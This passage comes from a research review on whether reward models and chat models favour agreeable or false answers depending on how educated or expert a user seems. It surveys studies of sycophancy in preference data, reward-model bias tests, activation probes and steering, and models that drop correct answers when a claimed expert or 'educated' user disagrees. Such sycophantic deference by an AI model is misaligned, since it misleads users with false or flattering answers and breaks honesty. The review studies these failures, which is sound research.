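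Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena come closer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena's voters as a large and changing public. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), however, report in *Chatbot Arena* that the votes agree well with those of expert raters. Most votes are therefore unlikely to be badly mistaken, but good average agreement could still hide a minority of voters who share a misconception on certain questions.

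Thumbs-up and heart buttons also make the user the rater. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider it plausible that at least a small minority of users reward harmful answers. But few people press the buttons. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, and that hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which users bonded with the chatbot. The weights in the mixture formula therefore describe the users who react, who may differ from users as a whole, and many of their reactions concern topics that leave little room for factual error.

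Using separate contractors as raters breaks the connection between the user's sophistication and the rater's competence, provided that the choice of rater doesn't depend on how a prompt reads. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also removed prompts containing personally identifiable information from the training data, which would have made some users' backgrounds harder to infer. But a remark about schooling doesn't necessarily identify anyone, so Jimmy's introduction might well have stayed in the data.

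A company could restore the connection by accident while trying to improve its ratings. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that standard methods treat all feedback as equally reliable, although people know more about some parts of a task than others. They explore ways to choose which person to ask. Choosing by subject is sensible, but if a company sends technical-sounding medical questions to doctors and plainly worded ones to generalist contractors, mostly non-experts will rate the answers given to people who write like Jimmy, even though those people never rate anything themselves.

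### Raters who judge on someone else's behalf

A user's apparent sophistication can affect the scores even when one group of experts rates everything, because raters may choose the answer they think would suit the person who wrote the prompt. In the mixture formula, the shares P(k | x) stay the same, but P(a beats b | x, k) varies with x. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because every rater sees the same cues in the prompt.

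Suppose an expert has to choose between a correct but dense paragraph about traces of ancient pigment and a plain sentence saying that the statues were white. The expert picks the paragraph for Williams, but may decide that Jimmy would learn nothing from it and pick the plain sentence for him. If experts picked the plain sentence for Jimmy 55% of the time, the paragraph's margin over it would be −0.20 for him.

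Ouyang and colleagues gave contractors instructions that left some room for this. They asked contractors to infer what the user wanted and, during training, to prioritize helpfulness when it conflicted with other goals. They asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. But they also told contractors to assume that users want the truth, and an expert probably wouldn't choose an answer they knew was false when a plain, true one was available. Raters might more plausibly prefer an answer for Jimmy that leaves out a complication or a warning. This route therefore seems more likely to produce incomplete answers than false ones, but we don't know how often raters reason this way.

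### Level shifts and changes of ranking

Either route matters only if it changes how the answers to a prompt compare. A level shift f(x), which can depend on the prompt x but not on the answer, moves the scores of all answers to that prompt equally, so it cancels out within each pair of answers.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that a level shift makes no difference to the policy either. Two reward functions that differ only by some f(x) lead to the same optimal policy, which satisfies

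π(a | x) / π(b | x) = [π_ref(a | x) / π_ref(b | x)] · exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β)

Training multiplies the starting model's odds of giving answer a instead of b by a factor that depends only on the margin. With β set to 1, the margins in the statue example multiply the odds of "painted" over "white" by 3.5 for Williams and by 0.7 for Jimmy. If novices are right 55% of the time, the factors are 4.9 and 1.6. Training pushes the policy toward the false answer only when the ranking changes. If the margin only shrinks, training still pushes the policy toward the truth, but less strongly, so Jimmy could benefit less than Williams. A level shift has no effect on the odds because it leaves the margin unchanged.

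Because f(x) is arbitrary, Bradley–Terry scores for different prompts have no common scale. *CharacterFlywheel* encountered this problem when it used low average scores to find difficult prompts. Long conversations scored lower overall, and the method selected four times too many role-playing and romantic chats. It then switched to comparing the spread of each prompt's scores, which doesn't change when all of them shift by the same amount.

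Models that predict reactions to single replies learn that some kinds of conversation get more approval than others, regardless of the reply's quality. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied so much between types of conversation that reward models could predict approval by recognizing the type instead of judging the reply.

Some training methods explicitly cancel level shifts. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) discuss one called GRPO in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. GRPO has the policy write several answers to a prompt and standardizes their scores against one another. This removes a shift common to all the answers but not a preference among them. If a reward model scores a warm tone higher when the prompt mentions one demographic group and a direct list higher when it mentions another, the policy still learns to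 answer the two prompts differently.

A test of a real reward model therefore needs at least two answers to the same question, each scored once with Jimmy's biography in the prompt and once with Williams's. If "painted" scores two points lower for Jimmy, "white" may also score two points lower, which would leave the gap between them unchanged.

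## What preference data and reward models actually favor

Some of the comparisons that companies use to train reward models are public, and so are many reward models. Researchers have used both to test whether an answer is more likely to be preferred if it agrees with the user. They have paid less attention to who the user seems to be.

### Agreement in the comparison data

The first evidence that matching the user's views predicts raters' choices came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the public collection of Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, including which was more truthful, which was more empathetic and which came closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a regression to the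 crowdworkers' choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight. The formula works like the Bradley–Terry model, except that a weighted sum of named features replaces the difference in scores. The weights therefore show which features make a reply more likely to be chosen.

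The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in a separate test set, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although its rank depended on details of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win.

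This doesn't show whether the agreement was a mistake. A reply should agree with a user who correctly says that the statues were painted, and a rater who prefers that reply has made no error. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count agreement as a failure only where the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They used a language model to label each user claim, for example as valid, contested or invalid, and to place each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 trial items, the model matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

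The graded data contained 41,783 instances in which the user had made at least one claim. They came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in five countries chose among four answers.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
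| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates correspond to leads of about 0.36 and 0.1 points, respectively. Two other graders found gaps in the same direction.

The more agreeable answer's advantage was often largest when the user was right. For valid factual claims, it was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable answer led by 2.3 points on these claims. The advantage also did not vary consistently with the consequences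 of an error. It was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because raters generally like agreement. They add that if most users in a dataset are right, agreeing with them and telling the truth usually go together, so a reward model could learn to score agreement itself even when the agreement it was trained on was deserved. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar produced this kind of confusion between correlated features in their experiments. Whether it happens with these datasets is still open, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the raters' choices but did not train reward models on them.

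Raters favored agreeable answers more strongly when the user had shown little willingness to hear disagreement. This result comes closer to the worry about Jimmy and Williams, because raters' preferences vary with something the prompt reveals about its writer. In Chatbot Arena, where the writer is also the voter, people who don't want correction may simply be voting against it. However, the comparison is between different conversations, and users who resist correction may also raise different subjects.

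The differences between datasets might also depend on who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to vote for the answer that repeats it. The larger gaps in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena would fit this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their instructions, their subjects and the models that wrote the answers, so comparing them does not test it.

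### What reward models do with a stated misconception

A reward model could favor agreement with the user more or less strongly than its training data does. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half of them from a benchmark of common falsehoods and a podcast about health myths. In each prompt, the user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed, a bare correction, and a correction that explained why the user was wrong.

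The agreeing answer beat the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually lost to the correction with an explanation, but still won 45% of the time for the most difficult misconceptions. The team measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to the misconception being true.

These figures come from an intentionally hard test. For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 answers that agreed with it and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest. The 95% therefore comes from comparing a highly polished falsehood with a short, plain truth, so some of the difference may be due to length and style. The much better result for corrections that came with an explanation resembles what Raghunath and colleagues found in Bangalore, where adding a sentence or two of explanation made correct medical advice far more popular.

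Sharma and colleagues also showed the agreeing answers and the explained corrections to crowdworkers, who could not look anything up. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder. They had not written the prompts and had no particular reason to share the misconceptions. More ratings from people like them might not fix the reward model's errors on difficult questions.

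Public reward models show a similar pattern on less carefully selected answers. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40%. That 30–40% may include questions on which the models would have favored the wrong answer regardless of who asked or what the user believed.

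Another of the Claude 2 experiments shows more directly that words in a prompt can change the ranking of answers. Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange before the conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 sampled answers, its picks were less sycophantic with this exchange than without it. A level shift could not have changed which answer it picked. Unlike a remark about schooling, an explicit request for the truth is a good reason to rank answers differently. But the experiment shows that what a user writes can affect whether a reward model of this kind favors a true answer or a pleasing one.

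A reward model that favors agreement could also harm less educated users even if it doesn't respond to how educated they seem. Suppose it gives the same bonus to agreement for everyone, and people with less schooling state more misconceptions. Training would then produce more false answers for them because they would give the model more false claims to agree with. When they asked questions without stating a belief, they would get the same answers as anyone else. A test for conditioning on sophistication must therefore use questions in which the user doesn't state a belief.

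### AI judges and their instructions

When AI systems rate answers, their preferences depend partly on developers' instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined whether well-meant instructions can reward inappropriate agreement. From a catalog of 3,602 values found in AI conversations, they selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for these values without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

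Each value had one rubric that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, using rewards based on each of the 40 rubrics. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases under the emphasizing rubrics and 36.93% under the opposing ones, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was 0.34 points after ten steps and grew throughout training. The emphasizing rubric produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, with the largest difference, 5.98 points, for supportiveness.

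With a neutral judge, the rate was already 37.89%, so the emphasizing rubrics added about two percentage points, and most of the inappropriate agreement had other causes. The researchers had also picked values likely to show an effect. When they chose 20 at random, some rubrics increased agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that careless wording can introduce a bias that training then strengthens, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial systems.

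Replacing human raters with an AI judge removes one source of error but may add another. The judge applies the same rubric to every user, so the rubrics in this experiment would not by themselves lead it to treat Jimmy and Williams differently. A rubric that asked the judge to consider the user's background might, for example if the judge regarded leaving out a complication as tactful.

### The same answer for different users

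Researchers can test whether a reward model reacts to the user by holding an answer fixed and changing the description of the person who asked. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) did this with three public reward models in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*. They used Reddit posts to derive six psychological profiles, including "Distressed-Vulnerable" for anxious people seeking reassurance and "Driven-Assertive" for people focused on achievement. GPT-4o answered 127 questions about opinions and personal dilemmas without seeing a profile. Each reward model then scored each answer seven times, once with each profile in the prompt and once with none.

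When the prompt described a distressed user, the reward model ArmoRM scored answers 0.76 standard deviations higher, while two others, DeBERTa-RM and Skywork-RM, scored them 1.08 and 1.12 standard deviations lower. Most of the drop in those two seems to come from the presence of a profile rather than its content, since describing a driven user lowered their scores by similar amounts (1.11 and 1.02).

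Harry and colleagues infer that a language model trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritize vulnerable users, and one trained with Skywork-RM to neglect them. Their experiment doesn't support this conclusion, because it scored only one answer to each question. It shows that describing the user changes the scores, but not whether the description changes how answers rank or shifts all their scores equally. The lower scores might also have been reasonable, since GPT-4o wrote the answers without knowing that the user was distressed, and so the answers ignored that distress.

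Demir and colleagues separated the two by using several answers per question. They started with pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as black or white, or as female or male, choosing pairs where this difference should not affect the answer. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a recent Skywork reward model scored each answer under both versions of its prompt. The researchers kept only answers that did not mention race or gender, so that the text was identical in both cases.

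| Words swapped in the prompt | Average gain under the white or male prompt | How often that prompt gave the higher score | Gain for answers written for the white or male prompt | Gain for answers written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white | +0.243 | 69.0% | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Female / male | +0.236 | 73.8% | +0.379 | +0.088 |

The same answer usually scored higher when the prompt described a white or male person. This gain was larger for answers written for the white or male prompt, so it was not a pure level shift. The average of the last two columns is the part of the gain that all answers share, about 0.24 points for both race and gender. Half the difference between the columns is the bonus an answer receives when the reward model scores it under the prompt it was written for, about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender.

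The shared part has no effect on training, but the bonus changes how answers compare. Suppose two answers, one written for each version of a prompt, would be equally good without the bonus. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the bonus gives the answer written for the version being used a 52% chance of winning when the versions differ by race, and 54% when they differ by gender. Switching to the other version makes the other answer the favorite, but the bonus is small enough that this reversal happens only when the answers are nearly equal in quality. In the invented statue example, the margin between "painted" and "white" had to move by 1.6 points between Williams and Jimmy. The bonus moves the margin between two answers by 0.18 points for race and 0.29 for gender.

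These averages may understate what a policy could exploit. The model that wrote the answers was trained on conversations without references to people, so its answers to the two versions of a prompt probably differed little. A policy that earns the bonus repeatedly may learn to make those answers differ more, as happened in the researchers' training runs. But the test does not show that any of the favored answers were less true, since an answer can suit its prompt because of its tone or examples. The test also did not cover education, because Demir and colleagues varied race and gender instead.

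### Larger reversals in less direct tests

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger changes in ranking. The researchers trained reward models on several public datasets, including Reddit forums where upvotes take the place of raters' choices, and then put short statements such as "I am a woman." in front of answers. When only one of two identical answers began with this statement, a reward model trained on a legal advice forum favored that answer 98.8% of the time. On ordinary pairs from the forum, it picked the answer with more upvotes 79% of the time. Adding the statement to only the less popular answer lowered that rate by 18 percentage points.

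Here the statement describes the writer of the answer, not the person who asked. When it appears before only one of the two answers, or differs between them, it can easily change which one scores higher. A user's biography comes before the question and is the same for every answer. The closest equivalent in the experiment is when both answers began with the same statement, and accuracy then changed by less than half a percentage point for every statement about gender or race. This suggests that a cue common to both answers mostly shifts their scores together, although overall accuracy could also stay the same if the cue made some correct rankings wrong and as many wrong rankings correct.

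Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the preference data. Before training on preference data, the underlying language models differed in which groups they favored. After training on the Reddit data, they all tended to favor answers from women and from black writers. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF instead tended to favor answers with no introduction, perhaps because a machine-written reply that begins "I am a woman" looks odd. The researchers reduced the bias's effect on accuracy by training on extra copies of the data with randomly chosen statements in front of the answers.

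Most users reveal more about themselves through how they write than through explicit statements. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples in which the better of two answers was already known. It used fixed rules to translate the examples from mainstream English into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. All 17 models were less accurate on the translated examples, by four percentage points on average and seven at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but reversed that ranking for the translated version.

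These changes in ranking come from writing style, but the researchers translated both the prompts and the answers, so we can't tell which translation caused the reversals. The translation rules may also have produced unnatural text. In earlier work, speakers of the dialect who checked some of the rules found that they preserved meaning well but produced only moderately natural text. In a separate comparison, Mire and colleagues scored the same content in mainstream English and African American Language. All 17 reward models scored mainstream English higher when a program had translated the texts. When people had written or translated them, nine models scored the African American Language version significantly higher and only six scored it lower.

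A speaker of African American Language may have any level of education, so the study doesn't test apparent sophistication. It does suggest a weaker version of the worry, that a reward model becomes less reliable when the language is unfamiliar. Such a reward model would make more random errors, without having learned to favor any particular misconception.

### The missing experiment

No published test appears to compare how reward models score a true answer and a popular misconception while varying how educated or expert the user seems. Audits of reward models have focused on other characteristics. For example, *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which examines whose opinions seven reward models favor, uses groups defined by age, disability, gender, race and religion, among others. The missing test could be built from existing collections of misconceptions, methods for producing large numbers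 of true and false answers, and public reward models that can score them without new training.

The questions should have a clear true answer and a popular false one, and the user should not state either. Ideally, surveys would already show that less educated people are more likely to believe the false answer, as in the medical complaints from Bangalore. In a second set of questions, the popular answer should be true. If the true answer's lead over the false one shrinks for Jimmy on both sets, the reward model is probably just less sensitive to quality when he asks. If it shrinks only where the popular answer is false, the reward model has linked him with misconceptions.

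Each question would appear with several descriptions of the user. Some prompts could state the user's schooling or profession, and others could convey it only through spelling and vocabulary. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) recommends this variety because different signals of the same characteristic can lead to different results. It advises researchers to use signals that real users give, report the results for each one separately, and check what else each one conveys. Jimmy's introduction, for example, mentions a small town in Texas as well as his schooling, and a reward model might react to either.

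The answers have to be the same for all users. Each question needs a true answer in plain words, a true answer in technical language, and false answers in both styles, all similar in length and confidence. Otherwise, a reward model that favors plain language for Jimmy could seem to favor falsehood because the false answer was the plainer one. Another pair could compare a complete answer with one that leaves out an important warning.

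The main measure is the difference between two margins:

D = [r(x_W, true) − r(x_W, false)] − [r(x_J, true) − r(x_J, false)]

Here x_W is the question as Williams asks it and x_J is the same question from Jimmy. D is positive if the true answer has a larger margin for Williams than for Jimmy, but both margins have to be reported too, because the same D can have different consequences. The following scores are invented.

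| Williams: true, false | Jimmy: true, false | D | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, 3.7 | 3.0, 1.7 | 0 | Level shift with no effect on training |
| 5.0, 3.7 | 5.0, 4.6 | 0.9 | Training pushes toward the truth for both, but less strongly for Jimmy |
| 5.0, 3.7 | 4.4, 4.7 | 1.6 | Training pushes toward the truth for Williams and toward the misconception for Jimmy |
| 4.4, 4.7 | 4.4, 4.7 | 0 | The same error for both |

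The third row describes the result that would support the worry. A few questions with that result would be weak evidence, because reward scores also change with irrelevant details of wording. Researchers would have to count how often the true answer wins only for Williams and how often it wins only for Jimmy. Suppose 1,000 questions produce 60 reversals of the first kind and 40 of the second. If both kinds were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. A split of 80 to 20 would almost never occur by chance. The comparison should also include pairs of users with the same education but different hobbies, to show how many reversals result from changing any biographical detail.

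A convincing result would hold across several descriptions of the user, including some based on writing style alone, and when the true answer is in plain language. It should also hold in more than one reward model, since the three that Harry and colleagues tested reacted to the same users in opposite ways.

Even a clear reversal would not identify its cause. The reward model might have learned the pattern from raters or from stereotypes in the text used to pretrain the underlying language model. Researchers could run the test on the language model before it learns from preference data, as Kumar and colleagues did for gender and race. They could then collect two sets of ratings for the same prompts and answers, one from the people who wrote the prompts and one from randomly assigned raters, and train a reward model on each. If less expert people's errors cause the reversals, reversals should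 be more common in the reward model trained on the prompt writers' ratings.

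## How a language model infers competence and what it does with the inference

Even if a reward model scored "white" above "painted" when Jimmy asks, the policy would need to pick up the same cues while writing its answer to learn to treat him differently. Researchers have found internal representations of a user's education and expertise in several language models, and have altered them to see how the answers change. Most effects on correctness arise when someone proposes an answer. Models then often defer more readily to people who seem more expert.

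### Reading a user's traits from a model's activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. If these numbers differ consistently between conversations with more and less educated users, a simple classifier can tell the two groups apart. To build one, researchers run labeled conversations through the model and record the activations h at a chosen layer. They then fit a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. For two groups, the formula is

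P(user is educated | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers then test the probe on conversations they did not use to fit it.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the user's education, but the model may not use that information. Steering tests whether it matters. While the model writes, researchers add a multiple of a direction v that separates the two groups:

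h′ = h + αv

If the answers change, and adding a random direction doesn't have the same effect, the direction can influence what the model writes.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) applied both techniques to Llama-2-13b-chat, an open chat model from Meta. The probes were trained on 80% of 13,900 synthetic conversations with labeled users and tested on the rest. The best probes correctly identified the user's age category 98% of the time, education 96% and income 97%. Synthetic users probably make this easier, because a language model asked to play someone with little schooling may exaggerate. With real users, accuracy reached 78% after six turns of conversation.

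Steering changed the content of answers as well as their style. When a user asked about traveling to Hawaii, the model's original answer included both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered the model toward a low-income user, its answer was that there were no direct flights. This is closer to the worry about Jimmy than a change of vocabulary is, since the user had expressed no opinion about flights. But we can't tell from one example how often an inferred trait changes the facts in an answer.

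The model's estimate of who the user is can also change during a conversation. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes probes for the user's age in the activations of Llama-3.2 3B, a newer and smaller model. When a user of a different age took over without saying so, the activations typically reflected the change within about one turn. If education works similarly, Jimmy's later messages could outweigh his introduction, or reveal his schooling if he never mentioned it.

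### A direction for expertise

Fuentes and Mueller's expertise vector comes from short statements instead of whole conversations. They wrote one set of sentences in which users sound like experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another in which they sound like novices. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets:

e = mean(h for expert statements) − mean(h for novice statements)

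To score a new prompt, Fuentes and Mueller measured how far the activations at its last token lie in this direction:

E = h · e / ‖e‖

The researchers studied three open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They had GPT-5 write 100 work-related questions for each of 20 common professions, then added a line about the user to each question. In nearly every profession, the score on the vector was higher when the user claimed to work in the relevant field than when the user named an unrelated job. The vector therefore reflects whether the user's expertise fits the question, at least when the user states a profession.

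Steering toward expertise raised the reading level of the answers, and steering away lowered it, by amounts that varied with the profession. But reading level doesn't measure accuracy, since "the statues were white" gets almost the same score as "the statues were painted". The researchers also limited each answer to 100 tokens, so the test would have missed it if an answer to a novice left out a warning that normally comes at the end.

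The vector can affect hiring decisions as well as vocabulary. In one task, the models read 111 résumés for an IT job and answered yes or no to each candidate. Steering Gemma-2-2B toward expertise raised the share it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering away lowered it to 24.8%. Steering Llama-3-8B away from expertise lowered its share from 95.3% to 41.2%. Without steering, though, the candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Steering along a direction can therefore change a model's decision even if the model ordinarily relies on something else.

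Fuentes and Mueller also examined whether a user's race, gender or income changed the expertise score. Most of the differences they found inside the models did not appear in the reading level of the answers. The main exception was income, since users who said they had a low income received simpler answers. The differences in scores did not follow a single stereotype. Gemma-2-2B gave white and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, whereas Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The evidence for race and gender is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because the paper's summary of the same results reports no significant differences between those groups. In the hiring task, neither the expertise scores nor the hiring rates differed significantly by race or gender.

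In the two larger models, "I'm a college graduate" produced a higher expertise score than "I never attended college", and graduates generally received more complex answers. The researchers compared the models with their base versions, which had learned only to continue text. Later training left the order of the groups' expertise scores largely unchanged but widened the gap in reading level between the answers given to more and less educated users. This suggests that a model learns from ordinary text to associate schooling with expertise, and that later training teaches it to adjust its language accordingly. That training includes written examples as well as preference data, so the comparison doesn't show that raters caused the wider gap.

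### When the user disputes a correct answer

A 2026 experiment used the education direction in Llama-2-13b-chat to test correctness directly. Each of 1,000 conversations began with a grade-school arithmetic problem and a correct answer from the assistant, and then the user confidently insisted on a wrong answer. For example, the assistant might calculate that nine eggs at $2 each bring in $18, and the user would reply that the answer was $22.

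Without steering, the model accepted the user's wrong answer 62% of the time. Steering it toward an educated user raised this to 97%, and steering it toward an uneducated one lowered it to 39%. Steering in a random direction made no difference, so the result was not simply due to disturbing the activations.

In the reverse case, the assistant began with $22 and the user correctly replied $18. The model almost always accepted the correction when steered toward an educated user, and was more likely to reject it when steered toward a less educated one.

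The model corrects Jimmy more often than Williams when both users are wrong, but when both are right, it is more likely to accept Williams's correction and to repeat its own mistake to Jimmy. This doesn't quite match the worry about Jimmy. The inference changes how readily the model accepts a correction, but seems to do little to help it judge whether the correction is right, since it accepts nearly all of an educated user's corrections, whether they are right or wrong.

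The experiment has several limitations. The assistant's first answer was already part of the conversation, so the model had not necessarily shown that it could solve the problem. The steering may also have had a stronger effect than an ordinary introduction would. The education direction may partly represent related traits such as age, income or confidence, and testing a random direction doesn't control for those. The experiment also didn't compare the model before and after preference training, so the deference could have come from text in which people concede to experts. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and by late 2026 it was far behind current models in arithmetic.

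### When deferring makes sense

People reasonably give more weight to the opinions of those who know more. If an experienced programmer tells a coding assistant that its fix won't work, the assistant has better reason to reconsider than if a beginner says so. The same could apply to arithmetic when the model is poor at it.

Suppose the model's answer is correct with probability m and the user's with probability u, and their mistakes are independent. Once they give different answers, the odds that the user is right and the model wrong, compared with the reverse, are

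u(1 − m) : m(1 − u)

When the user and the model disagree, the user's answer is more likely to be right if the user is more accurate than the model. If the user is right 90% of the time and the model 60%, the odds are 6 to 1 in the user's favor, and the model should defer. If the model is instead right 99% of the time, the odds are 11 to 1 in its favor. Deferring to Williams, the more educated user, but not to Jimmy could therefore make a weak model more accurate overall, provided that schooling predicts who is right.

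The model in the arithmetic experiment, however, did not have to rely on the user's reputation, because it could redo the sum and the user had offered no argument to weigh against the result. Its replies were shorter when it accepted the educated user's answer, which suggests that it did not check more carefully. When a model can check its work, doing so protects both users, because it exposes Williams's mistake and confirms Jimmy's correction. Deferring to an educated user is easier to defend when the answer is hard to check or the user has evidence that the model lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient, for instance, may know something that was not in the question.

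Rational deference should also depend on how sure the model is. Guo, Yan and colleagues tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4, in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026). They asked each model the same multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times and measured how much its answers varied. In a separate conversation, the model chose an answer, and the user then suggested a different option, which was always wrong.

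On economics questions, the seven models switched to the suggestion an average of 10.1% of the time when they had given the same answer in every earlier sample, and 37.6% of the time when their answers had varied. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 5.5% and 21.9%. In medical diagnosis, however, GPT-5.4 switched almost as often when its earlier answers were the same (16.6%) as when they varied (18.1%).

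Guo and colleagues found that models deferred more to users who seemed more expert, both when the models were uncertain and when their answers had been completely consistent. The first result fits the defense of deferring. The second is harder to justify, although a model that gives the same answer 100 times can still be wrong. Either way, apparent expertise still affects models much newer than Llama 2.

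### Claims of expertise and professional rank

The effect doesn't appear in every test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put a user's wrong opinion before multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. When the user gave only the opinion, the seven open models they tested agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate practitioner or an expert, which changed each model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4%.

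To find out why, they compared the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for the three levels of expertise and found that they largely overlapped. They concluded that the models do not represent a user's expertise, which seems too strong, because they examined the model's last layer and plotted only the main ways in which the activations varied. Fuentes and Mueller found their expertise vector in the middle layers of a closely related model, where a smaller difference could exist without standing out in such a plot. The behavioral result still holds, and it shows that a model can have information about expertise without acting on it.

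Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) found the opposite in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. They gave three open models questions from medical licensing exams, each followed by a one-line hint that someone thought a particular wrong answer was correct. When the hint came from a "Board-Certified Physician", accuracy on questions the models had answered correctly without a hint fell to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student had little effect.

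The two experiments differ in several ways, any of which might matter. Wang, Li and colleagues paired people with academic subjects at random, so a statistics novice might be answering a question about physics. Joswin and colleagues matched the profession to the question and used recognized ranks instead of descriptions of skill. They also put the hint after the medical question, whereas Wang, Li and colleagues put the opinion before the academic one. Joswin and colleagues argue that models may discount users' claims about themselves, since anyone can claim to be an expert, but Wang, Li and colleagues found that models agreed more with "I believe" than with "they believe".

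The physician in the medical experiment was a third person, not the user, which is the most important difference for the worry about sophistication. Williams's doctorate might have the same effect when she disputes an answer, but this experiment doesn't show that it would.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, had earlier tested 11 open models in mathematics, law and medicine. They attributed endorsements of right and wrong answers to people of four ranks, from student to senior professional. In many cases, endorsements from higher ranks influenced the models more, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. For example, a version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without an endorsement. A physician's endorsement of the right answer raised its accuracy by 38.1 percentage points. A physician's endorsement of a wrong answer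 lowered it by 35.6 points, compared with 1.9 points for a first-year student's.

The pattern was less regular than the paper's summary implies. On at least three of the four sets of questions, Qwen-2.5-14B became more accurate after students endorsed wrong answers, which suggests that its original score did not measure its ability well. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters instead of letting the model write, so models trained to reason before answering could not do so. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much authority would sway those models in normal use.

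They also found that style and rank are connected inside a model. They calculated a direction for expert style from correct answers written as a professor or a high school student might write them, without mentioning either. Subtracting this direction made the model less influenced by a named expert's endorsement of a wrong answer. A model might therefore respond to polished writing much as it does to a title, which matters because few users state their qualifications. However, the direction was calculated from answers, not from users' questions.

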